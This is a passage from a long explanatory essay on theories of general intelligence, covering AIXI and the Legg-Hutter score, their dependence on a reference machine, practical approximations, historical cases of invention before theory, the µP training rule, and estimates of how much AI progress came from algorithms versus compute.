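Hutter extended the method to an agent that acts. At each step the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI chooses the action

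aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q).

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, t is the present step, and m is the number of further steps the agent plans ahead. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program of ℓ(q) bits, and Σ(q) adds up the weights of all programs that fit one possible history. A program fits if the reference machine, given the program and the actions a₁ to aₜ₊ₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. Each Σ(or) sums over every observation and reward the environment might return at a step, each max picks the best action at that step, and "arg max" gives the best action rather than its value.

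Suppose only two environments still fit the agent's experience, and their programs are 5 and 8 bits long. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, a ratio of 8 to 1, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9.

| Action | Reward in the first environment | Reward in the second | Expected reward | Expected reward with the lengths swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

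An agent that plans for one step chooses A. On another reference machine, the first environment might need 8 bits and the second only 5, just as a sentence can be shorter in one language than in another. The same agent would then choose B.

The swap matters less to an agent that plans further ahead. Action A reveals which environment the agent is in, but B doesn't, because it gives the same reward in both. With the lengths swapped and n steps to play, choosing B every time gives a total reward of n/2. Trying A once and then keeping the better action gives n/9 + 4(n − 1)/9 on average. The two totals are equal at eight steps, and trying A first is better from nine steps on. AIXI therefore explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward, without a separate rule for curiosity.

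### A score for any agent

The Legg-Hutter score is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ ∈ E) 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing actions from past experience, and Υ is its score. E is the set of all environments μ that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on the reference machine, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

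If the game with actions A and B lasts one step, its two environments add 1/32, or 0.031, to the score of an agent that chooses A and 0.018 to the score of one that chooses B. If the two environments' program lengths are swapped, choosing A adds only 0.004, while choosing B still adds 0.018.

Legg and Hutter arrived at this formula by comparing psychologists' definitions of intelligence, which they condensed into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess, a fairly complicated task. A basic program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and a version that also remembers earlier steps and plans two steps ahead scores higher still.

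Nobody can calculate the score exactly because, like Chollet's measure, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one that no program can compress much. They can't check this for every program, but they can run many statistical tests and improve them over time. If they defined randomness by the tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

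A more serious problem for AGI is that the score does not show what counts as human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter suggest that a human might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. An average over all computable environments may therefore be a poor measure of whether a program can match people at the things people do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also objects to basing a definition of intelligence on a preference for simple explanations.

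### How much depends on the reference machine

The choice of reference machine matters fairly little for prediction. Any reference machine can run another's programs through a translator, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. This adds a limited number of prediction errors, after which the predictions are as good as before.

The choice of universal prior can affect AIXI permanently. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) described the results on AIXI's optimality, unlike those for prediction, as "not yet strong enough to allay all doubts". Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that these doubts were justified.

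For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "always press the left button", it is possible to design a reference machine that gives about 99% of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent breaks the rule and gives no reward from then on. An agent that follows the rule never learns whether the punishment is real, because it could only find out by breaking the rule. If the best possible reward is 1, AIXI expects at most 0.01 from breaking the rule, so it follows the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 from following it.

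In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third digit right. With the wrong reference machine, AIXI would follow this rule and do worse than a coin toss, which is right half the time. Planning further ahead made the agent explore in the game with actions A and B, but here it prevents exploration, because an agent that cares about the future has more to lose. An agent that looked only one step ahead would predict well.

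A predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took.

The Legg-Hutter score has the same weakness. For any computable rule, even "do nothing", there is a reference machine under which it gets almost the highest possible score. Under another, an AIXI built for a different machine gets almost the lowest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

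Nobody would choose such a machine on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call their examples unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translator to and from some ordinary machine would not solve this, because "ordinary" would also need a definition and some bad machines would still pass. In the 99% example, the bad machine needs a translator of only 7 bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends mostly on how complicated the rule is, so a simple rule needs only a short one.

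Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp, which eventually does as well on average as the best possible agent, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions even when it calculates that they will probably be disastrous. Exploration is safe only in environments where every mistake can be reversed. In other environments an agent needs good assumptions before it starts, and the theory does not supply them. People get some of these assumptions from evolution, and language models get them from training data.

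### An agent outside its world

AIXI's formula also treats the agent as separate from its environment. The later "max" terms assume that the agent will choose the best action by the same calculation at every future step. Suppose a robot runs on a computer that it could damage with its own arm. The formula allows the damage to change what the robot observes, but not how it makes decisions.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this problem in Embedded Agency. A real agent is part of its world and made of the same materials. It is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of the world. It can also change itself, by accident or on purpose. MIRI's research on reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner addressed the same problem.

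The problem gets worse when two AIXI agents play a game against each other. AIXI considers only environments that a computer can simulate, but no computer can simulate AIXI. So neither agent would consider its real opponent as a possibility, and the guarantee about prediction would no longer apply.

Genewein and colleagues mention the reflective oracle as a possible remedy. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. If a program requests a prediction of its own action and then does the opposite, as in the halting problem, the oracle answers at random. The program then takes each action half the time, which avoids a contradiction.

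*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory of AIXI to agents that are part of their environment. According to Genewein and colleagues, such an agent can consider environments that contain other universal agents. The extended theory still depends on the reference machine and describes ideal agents that nobody could build.

### What approximations have achieved

AIXI can be made computable by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers. Hutter described such a version, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020). There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text. Running each for a single operation would take about 5,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4, and the agent would have to repeat this before every action.

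Veness and colleagues built a version that ordinary computers can run, called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the list of all programs with a much smaller set of rules that predict the next bit from the last few bits. This set is still large, with 458,330 rules that look back at most five bits. A method called context tree weighting averages over all of them, giving more weight to simpler ones, and needs only a few updates for each new bit. To plan, the agent samples possible futures at random and examines the promising ones more closely.

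The agent was tested on nine small problems, including mazes, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the board. In one problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe scores 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two results that agree, it scores about +6.7, so a player should listen at least twice. The agent had to learn the rules and the odds by playing.

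Veness and colleagues called their results encouraging, and they were the first to show that AIXI could lead to a practical program. But their agent can learn only patterns that depend on recent events, and it lost some of AIXI's best features. The computer could not plan very far ahead, so they sometimes made the agent explore at random. In the earlier example with the lengths swapped, an agent that plans fewer than nine steps ahead would never try A without random exploration, but AIXI would.

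Other approximations exist, but none has led to a system that competes with language models. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, write that a scalable algorithm "remains elusive".

### What a definition of the ideal tells a builder

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless call the endpoint of machine intelligence "theoretically well understood". This is fair if it means that mathematicians know how AIXI is defined and what they can and cannot prove about it, but it does not mean that anyone knows how to get close to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI's theory has not been the main influence on modern AI, and that engineers may build superintelligence before anyone fully connects the theory with deep learning.

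AIXI has been compared with thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for an engine either. But thermodynamics lets engineers calculate the maximum efficiency of an engine. One that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/800 = 62.5% of that heat into work, so if it converts 40%, its designer knows how much improvement is possible. Nobody can calculate the highest possible Legg-Hutter score or the score of a particular language model, so a laboratory cannot use AIXI to measure how far its model is from the maximum.

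The theory helps answer whether machines could learn from much less data. According to the corrected scaling formula, a network trained only on the roughly 400 million tokens a person takes in by age thirty would have an extra prediction error of about 1.5 per token. If some program of 100 million bits predicts English as well as possible, the proof behind Solomonoff's guarantee limits his method's total extra error to 100 million × ln 2, or 69 million, which is 0.17 per token over the same text. In that case, the present inefficiency would come from how networks learn, not from a mathematical limit.

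However, the figure of 100 million bits is an assumption, because nobody knows the length of the shortest adequate program. If it were a billion bits, the limit would be 1.7 per token, which would not establish any advantage over the network. Solomonoff's method also gets its efficiency by testing every program, so the calculation does not show that a practical method could do as well. The calculation supports Chollet's view that much better learning may be possible, but it doesn't provide the method he seeks.

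### Whether training by prediction approximates the ideal

Genewein and colleagues argue that laboratories may already be approximating part of AIXI. Training a large model to predict text pushes it towards the same kind of weighted average that Solomonoff used. Suppose that 8 out of 9 training texts consist entirely of 1s and the rest consist entirely of 0s. Before the first symbol, the model has to choose a probability p for a 1. Its average error is

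−(8/9) ln p − (1/9) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 8/9. After it has read one symbol, the model should be almost certain of the next. A model that makes the smallest possible error therefore starts with probabilities that match the mixture of training texts and revises them as it reads, although its weights no longer change. This is how Solomonoff's method treats its programs, except that the probabilities come from the training data and not from program length.

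Training data can therefore take the place of a reference machine. Genewein and colleagues suggest that collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources may be the practical answer to choosing one. This is sensible because such data reflect the world in which the system will work. But Solomonoff's guarantee covers every computable source, while we have good reason to expect a trained model to predict well only on sources that resemble its data, so Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about new situations apply more to a trained model than to AIXI.

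Predicting text is also only half of what AIXI does, because it must choose actions too. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Catt and colleagues and by Kim and Lee showing that the predictor could in principle perform most of AIXI's functions. They would add explicit planning and a search through possible actions. They leave open how closely today's harnesses match this design, and how far reinforcement learning already teaches a model to plan internally.

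Calling something an approximation is also uninformative unless someone can measure how close it is. Leike and Hutter prove that a table of AIXI's choices over a long enough initial period would score almost as highly as AIXI, but nobody could fill it in. Similarly, a large enough network might predict almost as well as Solomonoff's method, but training would have to find the right weights. Engineers had already found that training by prediction worked, so this account, like Ma's principles, mostly explains their success after the fact.

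The comparison does show where present systems fall short. AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues compare it with a network and its training procedure rather than a finished model. AIXI revises its probabilities after every observation for as long as it runs, whereas a finished model can do this only in response to the text it is given. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning among the weaknesses of today's models, which agrees with test results. But AIXI has unlimited memory and keeps its whole history, so the theory offers little help with forgetting, the part of continual learning that engineers find hardest.

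## Whether machines have been built before they were understood

AIXI's failure to guide engineers would matter less if they could build AGI without a theory. Some inventions have needed a theory first, and others have not. Steam engines worked for more than a century before anyone could calculate the limit on their efficiency, but nobody could have built an atomic bomb without nuclear physics.

### Four inventions and their theories

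Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed the piston into the vacuum. Scientists already knew that air exerts pressure, but they had no theory of heat. In 1765 James Watt realised that the spray also cooled the cylinder, so the next load of steam had to reheat it. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel instead and cut coal use by more than half. Sadi Carnot did not work out the limit on an engine's efficiency until 1824, and thermodynamics took its modern form around 1850.

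Trial and error was enough to invent the steam engine and improve it for a century. Newcomen's engine turned less than 1% of its heat into work. Carnot's theory puts the limit at 1 − 300/373 = 20% for an engine that takes in steam at 373 kelvin and releases heat at 300, and higher for a hotter engine. Rudolf Diesel started from this theory in the 1890s, and although he had to abandon his original plan for burning the fuel, his 1897 engine turned about 26% of its heat into work.

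The Wright brothers achieved powered flight in December 1903 with only a partial theory of how wings work. Engineers had long used a formula in which lift equals a constant times the wing's area, the square of its speed and a number that depends on its shape, but mathematicians were only beginning to explain why wings produce lift. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 model wings. They found that the accepted constant, 0.005, should have been about 0.0033, which explained part of the shortfall.

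The formula let them apply measurements from a wing a few inches long to a full-sized aircraft. They might have succeeded without it by testing every wing at full size, but that was slow and dangerous. Otto Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot of the time, died in a crash in 1896 after about 2,000 flights.

The atomic bomb is the best example of a machine that needed theory. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium by accident in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about 600 grams of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would explode. A bare sphere actually needs about 50 kilograms, but their calculation persuaded governments that a bomb was possible. The United States tested one in July 1945.

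Trial and error would almost certainly have failed to produce an atomic bomb, because a lump of uranium that is too small doesn't explode even weakly. If each split atom causes 0.9 further splits on average, one split leads to about ten in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes two, about 80 doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium, in less than a millionth of a second. Nobody would have spent years separating uranium-235 at enormous cost without a reason to expect such an explosion.

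In communications, the theory came first but did not provide a design. Engineers had assumed that a message sent over a noisy line could be made more reliable only by sending it more slowly, for example by repeating every bit. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that errors can be made as rare as anyone likes at any rate below

W log₂(1 + S),

where W is the range of frequencies available and S is the power of the signal divided by that of the noise. With a million hertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 4 million bits a second.

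Shannon's proof also showed that a long code chosen at random will almost certainly be good. But the obvious way to decode it is to compare the received signal with every possible message, which takes about 10³⁰¹ comparisons for a message of 1,000 bits (Costello and Forney, 2006, *Channel Coding*). Researchers therefore spent decades on codes with an algebraic structure, which were easier to decode but stayed well short of Shannon's limit. At one error per 100,000 bits, the best of three early codes cut the power a transmitter needed by a factor of 1.7, while Shannon's theory allowed a factor of up to 13.

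In 1993, Claude Berrou and his colleagues presented turbo codes, which came close to Shannon's limit 45 years after he published it. Two simple decoders exchange estimates of the message until the estimates match. Robert Gallager had invented another good family of codes around 1960, but they needed too much calculation for the computers of the time, and most engineers forgot them until the 1990s. Engineers might have found such codes by experiment without Shannon's theorem, but they would not have known how close the codes were to the best possible result. AIXI does not give engineers a comparable way to measure how close their systems are to the best possible.

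### When trial and error is enough

Trial and error works when a builder can see partial success. Watt could measure how much water an engine pumped for each bushel of coal and keep any change that increased it. A builder with no such signal can copy the appearance of a working machine without getting closer to building one. In *Cargo Cult AI*, Levine compares the belief that language models are early AGI to a story about Pacific islanders who built replica landing strips after the Second World War and waited for supply planes. Levine argues that AGI will need new algorithms that can search for the causes of events, but accepts that neural networks became good at imitating people without any theoretical foundation.

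Deutsch believes AGI is more like the bomb, because he thinks no test can measure partial progress towards creating explanations. AI's progress on tests with unfamiliar games and long software tasks looks more like the steam engine's. This isn't conclusive, because scores on those tests could keep rising without any improvement in some other ability that AGI needs.

Theory may matter more for continued progress than for building the first machine. The economic historian Joel Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on why growth became continuous about two centuries ago. He found that inventions keep leading to further inventions only if people can explain scientifically why they work, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025). Econlib summarises his reasoning as being that people who know only how to do something can reach a dead end, because they don't know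 why their method works. This supports research into theory, but Mokyr studied whole economies over centuries. A laboratory might reach AGI before it runs out of improvements it can find by experiment.

### Evolution as a builder without a theory

Evolution produced human intelligence by random variation and selection, with no understanding of the result. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison of a termite colony's castle with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família. The two look alike, but no termite planned the castle as Gaudí planned the church. If blind selection can produce a brain, then building one does not logically require a theory of intelligence.

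The usual reply is that repeating evolution's search would take more computation than a builder could obtain. Cotra's evolution anchor estimates it at 10⁴¹ FLOP, and even that could be too low. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that anyone who asks how much search evolution needed must live on a planet where it succeeded. If only one planet in a billion with simple animals ever produces people, those people will still find that evolution succeeded on theirs, but a builder who repeated the process should expect to need a billion attempts, or about 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

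Similar abilities in distant species are some evidence against such extreme luck. Octopuses can solve puzzles, although their last common ancestor with humans was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. This suggests that some kinds of intelligence evolve fairly easily, but it does not show that the step Deutsch cares about, from ape to human, was easy.

Engineers can also search much more efficiently than evolution, where the only feedback on a change is whether the animal leaves more offspring. If they tested a small change to each weight in turn, a network with 100 billion weights would require 100 billion predictions to find the right direction for one step. Calculus gives the direction for every weight at once, using about twice the computation of a single prediction. Modern training is still a search by trial and error, but this mathematics made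 it practical. Engineers could use this theory of how to improve a network without knowing what intelligence is.

### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said at machine learning's main conference in December 2017 that the field had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers had many tricks that worked but that nobody could explain. François Chollet made a similar complaint in a news report reproduced on Deric Bownds' MindBlog (2018). He said that researchers choose a learning rate, which controls how much a network changes after each error, without understanding why one works better than another.

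In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He compared criticising engineers for lacking a theory to criticising Watt for not being Carnot. He also warned that the demand for theory had already done damage. Researchers, he wrote, had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because they could not prove that training would succeed, and had preferred methods that came with guarantees but worked less well.

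LeCun's general rule is too strong. Radio came before information theory, as he says, but Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves in the 1880s to test James Clerk Maxwell's equations. Cryptography is another exception. Windows on Theory's comment on the dispute, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), compares cryptography before Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman used number theory to let two strangers agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Centuries of trial and error with ciphers had not produced a way to do this.

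The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied that the problem was a lack of theory and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would help researchers teach one another. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. They were concerned because engineers adjust a network's design until the standard training method works on it, so a faster method can do worse on the same design. This is the kind of dead end that Mokyr's argument predicts, but researchers can escape it through careful experiments as well as through theorems.

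### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of how neural networks learn is now emerging. They accept LeCun's history of the steam engine and the aeroplane, and hope the theory will improve neural networks as aerodynamics improved aircraft. They call the theory learning mechanics because it would describe how a network's weights change during training, as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. Like the physics of gases, it would predict averages, such as the network's error, without following every weight.

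They give five lines of evidence:

- **Simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly.** If each layer only multiplies and adds, and the starting weights and data are suitable, the equations show that the network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple rules before complicated ones.
- **Limits in which the network becomes infinitely large.** In the version that Jacot and his colleagues studied in 2018, the weights hardly move, so the hidden layers never learn to detect anything new. Later researchers shrank the network's output further as it widened and found a limit in which the hidden layers do learn.
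- **Simple laws found by experiment.** Scaling laws are the best-known example.
- **A better understanding of settings such as the learning rate.** Researchers can now work out how some of these should change with the size of the network.
- **Behaviour that different networks share.** For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

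Another law found by experiment concerns the curvature of the error, meaning how steeply the error rises on either side of a weight's best value. Near that value, one training step multiplies the weight's distance from it by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature. With η = 0.1 and c = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots but ends up half as far away. With c = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step moves the weight farther away. The weight gets closer only if c is below 2/η, which is 20 here. In 2021 researchers found that when networks train on all their data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists have since explained fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises in ordinary networks.

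Much else is unexplained. In the corrected scaling formula, error falls as the number of weights grows, with an exponent of 0.348, and no theory can reliably predict such exponents before the experiment. Simon and colleagues also list as open problems why some training methods work better than others, what structure in real data makes learning possible, and how to define the features that a network learns. They expect a theory to solve ten such problems within the next decade, though they concede that theory still has little influence on everyday practice.

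Their evidence makes a theory of this kind look achievable, but much of it comes from simplified or infinitely wide networks. Even a complete learning mechanics would explain how trained systems learn but would not define intelligence. It would be useful for AGI only if it helped someone build or control a better system.

### A rule that made large networks cheaper to train

Theory has already helped engineers choose the learning rate. Training takes too long if the rate is too low, and can fail if it is too high because the weights overshoot. Engineers usually try several values and keep the best, but they can't afford to train a very large model many times. Values tested on a small model may not carry over, because the best learning rate changes when engineers widen the network by putting more units in each layer.

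Each unit in a hidden layer adds up n weighted inputs. While the weights are still random, positive and negative products largely cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of n. Engineers offset this by making the starting weights smaller in wider networks. However, the changes that a training step makes to the weights mostly push the total in the same direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to n.

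Adam, a standard method for training language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Suppose the rate is 0.001 and each input is about 1. With 256 inputs, one step can change a unit's weighted sum of its inputs by about 256 × 0.001 = 0.26. With 8,192 inputs, the change is about 8.2, which is 32 times as much and could easily ruin training. To keep the change at about 0.26, the engineer must divide the hidden layers' learning rate by 32.

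Lowering the rate for the whole network would cause a different problem. The weights that turn words into lists of numbers do not add up more terms when the network gets wider, so with a lower rate they would hardly learn. The maximal update parametrization, or µP, therefore gives each type of layer its own rule. When width increases from 256 to 8,192, the settings change as follows:

| Layer | Learning rate under Adam, usual method | Learning rate under Adam, µP | Size of starting weights, usual method | Size of starting weights, µP |
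|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden | Unchanged | Divided by 32 | Divided by 5.7 | Divided by 5.7 |
| Output | Unchanged | Divided by 32 | Divided by 5.7 | Divided by 32 |

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested the rule in *Tensor Programs V*. In a simple image network trained with a method older than Adam, the best learning rate changed about tenfold between those two widths under the usual settings, but stayed nearly the same with µP. They then tuned a small language model with about 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. All the tuning used 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

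The savings were even clearer for BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million weights. The team tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights, using shorter training runs. This took about as much computing as training BERT-large once, rather than 256 times. The settings they found also worked better than the published ones.

The GPT-3 experiment produced a model about as good as an original GPT-3 model twice its size, but µP may not account for all of the improvement. The team trained the new model with higher numerical precision because the usual format caused errors. When they retrained the original for comparison, they also mistakenly gave it a different way of tracking the positions of words. µP does not reliably transfer settings that prevent memorisation, such as weight decay. The theory also does not fully explain why a small model is wide enough to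 show which settings are best when it is still much worse at the task.

µP mainly makes training cheaper. OpenAI had trained the original GPT-3 models two years before this experiment, so the rule was not necessary for building them. Engineers could also have measured the best learning rate at several widths and fitted a curve. They might not have thought to treat each type of layer differently, though, and the wide networks in the experiments did worse under the usual settings even with the best single rate. The theory therefore improved the result as well as reducing the cost. Its role was much like that of the Wrights' lift formula, which also let builders test something small and then build something large.

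A large enough saving can make new things possible when money or chips are limited, but µP does not give a network an ability such as learning from a few examples. A theory that predicted scaling exponents might help more with developing such abilities. Researchers now have to train each new design to find out whether it learns from as little text as a child hears. With such a theory, they could calculate this before training and discard the designs that would not.

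## How much progress came from ideas and how much from computing power

µP saved compute, so it counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Comparing all such gains with the growth in computing power shows roughly how much of AI's progress came from better methods. It is harder to tell how many of those methods depended on new ideas, and how many of the ideas came from theory.

### The split between hardware, investment and algorithms

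Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms. These factors multiply, so each one's share of the growth is proportional to its logarithm. For example, a factor of 2 is one doubling and a factor of 4 is two, so the factor of 4 accounts for two thirds of their combined growth. The natural logarithms of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 are 0.41, 0.92 and 1.10, which add up to 2.42, so algorithms account for 1.10/2.42, or 45%, of the growth in effective compute.

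The figure for algorithms is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of 6. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mention one of 10, which covers more than pretraining. At the other end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, arrive at about 2.1 for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. With the other two factors unchanged, the shares are:

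| Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms | Investment | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| 3 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| 6 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| 10 | 64% | 25% | 11% |

Older fields of computing show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the AlexNet study that Cotra relied on, cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. Gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Grace considered these estimates optimistic, partly because problems with fast progress attract more attention.

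None of these percentages measures the contribution of theory. Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they measure how much models improved, subtract the improvement due to extra compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The remainder includes gains from theorems, lucky guesses and a great deal of tuning. It can also include gains from better training data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Deleting junk web pages from a training set may raise algorithmic efficiency more than explaining mathematically why training works.

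The measure also works poorly for ideas that make something possible for the first time. If an older method levels off before reaching a newer one's performance, no amount of compute will make the two equal, so the measure can't give a value. A breakthrough in continual learning might be an example.

### Two large changes or many small ones

Genewein and colleagues believe that algorithmic gains came largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tested this experimentally and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

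"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines the sources of a gain in language models' efficiency that an earlier estimate put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. The components included the rule for adjusting the weights, the method of tracking word order, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. Most of the newer versions cut the compute by less than half, and some made almost no difference.

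Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from the LSTM to the transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold saving. All the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving, so some of the gains must have overlapped. The team did not test better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or networks that use only some of their weights for each token. Including published estimates for these brings the total to about 76-fold, which is about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold figure.

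Much of the difference may come from scale. The team trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights and fitted a scaling law to each architecture. Ten times as much compute removed about 19% of the transformer's removable error but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the transformer's advantage grows with the compute budget. DeepMind's formula gives about a third for transformers, but it describes different text, divided into tokens differently. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the scaling laws are extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the LSTM would need 352 times as much compute to match an early transformer.

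The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a better rule for dividing compute between model weights and training text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla showed that both should grow about 3.2-fold. At the scale of 2023, this correction gave a 3.7-fold gain, if developers had really followed the earlier rule. All the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues count gave a combined 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two large changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

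The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The largest transformer tested took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, while the estimate for 2023 assumes 1.3 × 10²², more than 60,000 times as much. If the measured difference between the two scaling exponents is off by 25%, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. A harsher version of the same check gives a range from 17 to 2.2 million. The two large changes still supply most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the total. But engineers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have done little comparable work on LSTMs, so better settings might have improved the LSTM's results.

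One new design apparently outweighed all the smaller improvements, which is encouraging for people who want a new architecture but less so for people who want a theory. The transformer's inventors tried it on translation and found that it worked better than its predecessors and trained faster; they did not derive it from a theory of intelligence. DeepMind's rule also came from experiments.

These findings also make it harder to credit ideas and compute separately. For a model trained on 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. At the scale of 2023, the same ideas produced a gain of thousands of times. Much of the 45% of progress that the first calculation assigns to algorithms would therefore not have happened without the growth in compute that accounts for the other 55%. A laboratory with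 few chips could invent something as important as the transformer and drop it because a small test showed only a modest gain.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected their budgets to keep growing. If chips had stopped improving in 2012, researchers might have put more effort into methods that suit small computers and found better ones than they did.

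### How easily research replaces compute

If a laboratory cannot get more chips, it can hire more researchers and choose its experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, describes how well this works. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics. When both inputs count equally, it is

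Y = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is compute, L is research effort and Y is what they achieve together. All three start at 1. At σ = 0.5 both powers inside the brackets are −1, so if research effort rises tenfold while compute stays fixed, Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8. Even unlimited effort would only remove the 0.05, and Y would never exceed 2. At σ = 1, where the formula as written breaks down, Y is the square root of K × L.

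| Elasticity | Research effort × 10 | Research effort × 100 | Unlimited research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row describes the laboratory with ten ideas and enough chips for ten tests, where an eleventh idea adds nothing. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so a laboratory that bought more chips but had a fixed supply of ideas would reach the same ceilings. An elasticity below 1 therefore means a shortage of either input can limit progress, but it does not show which one is short.

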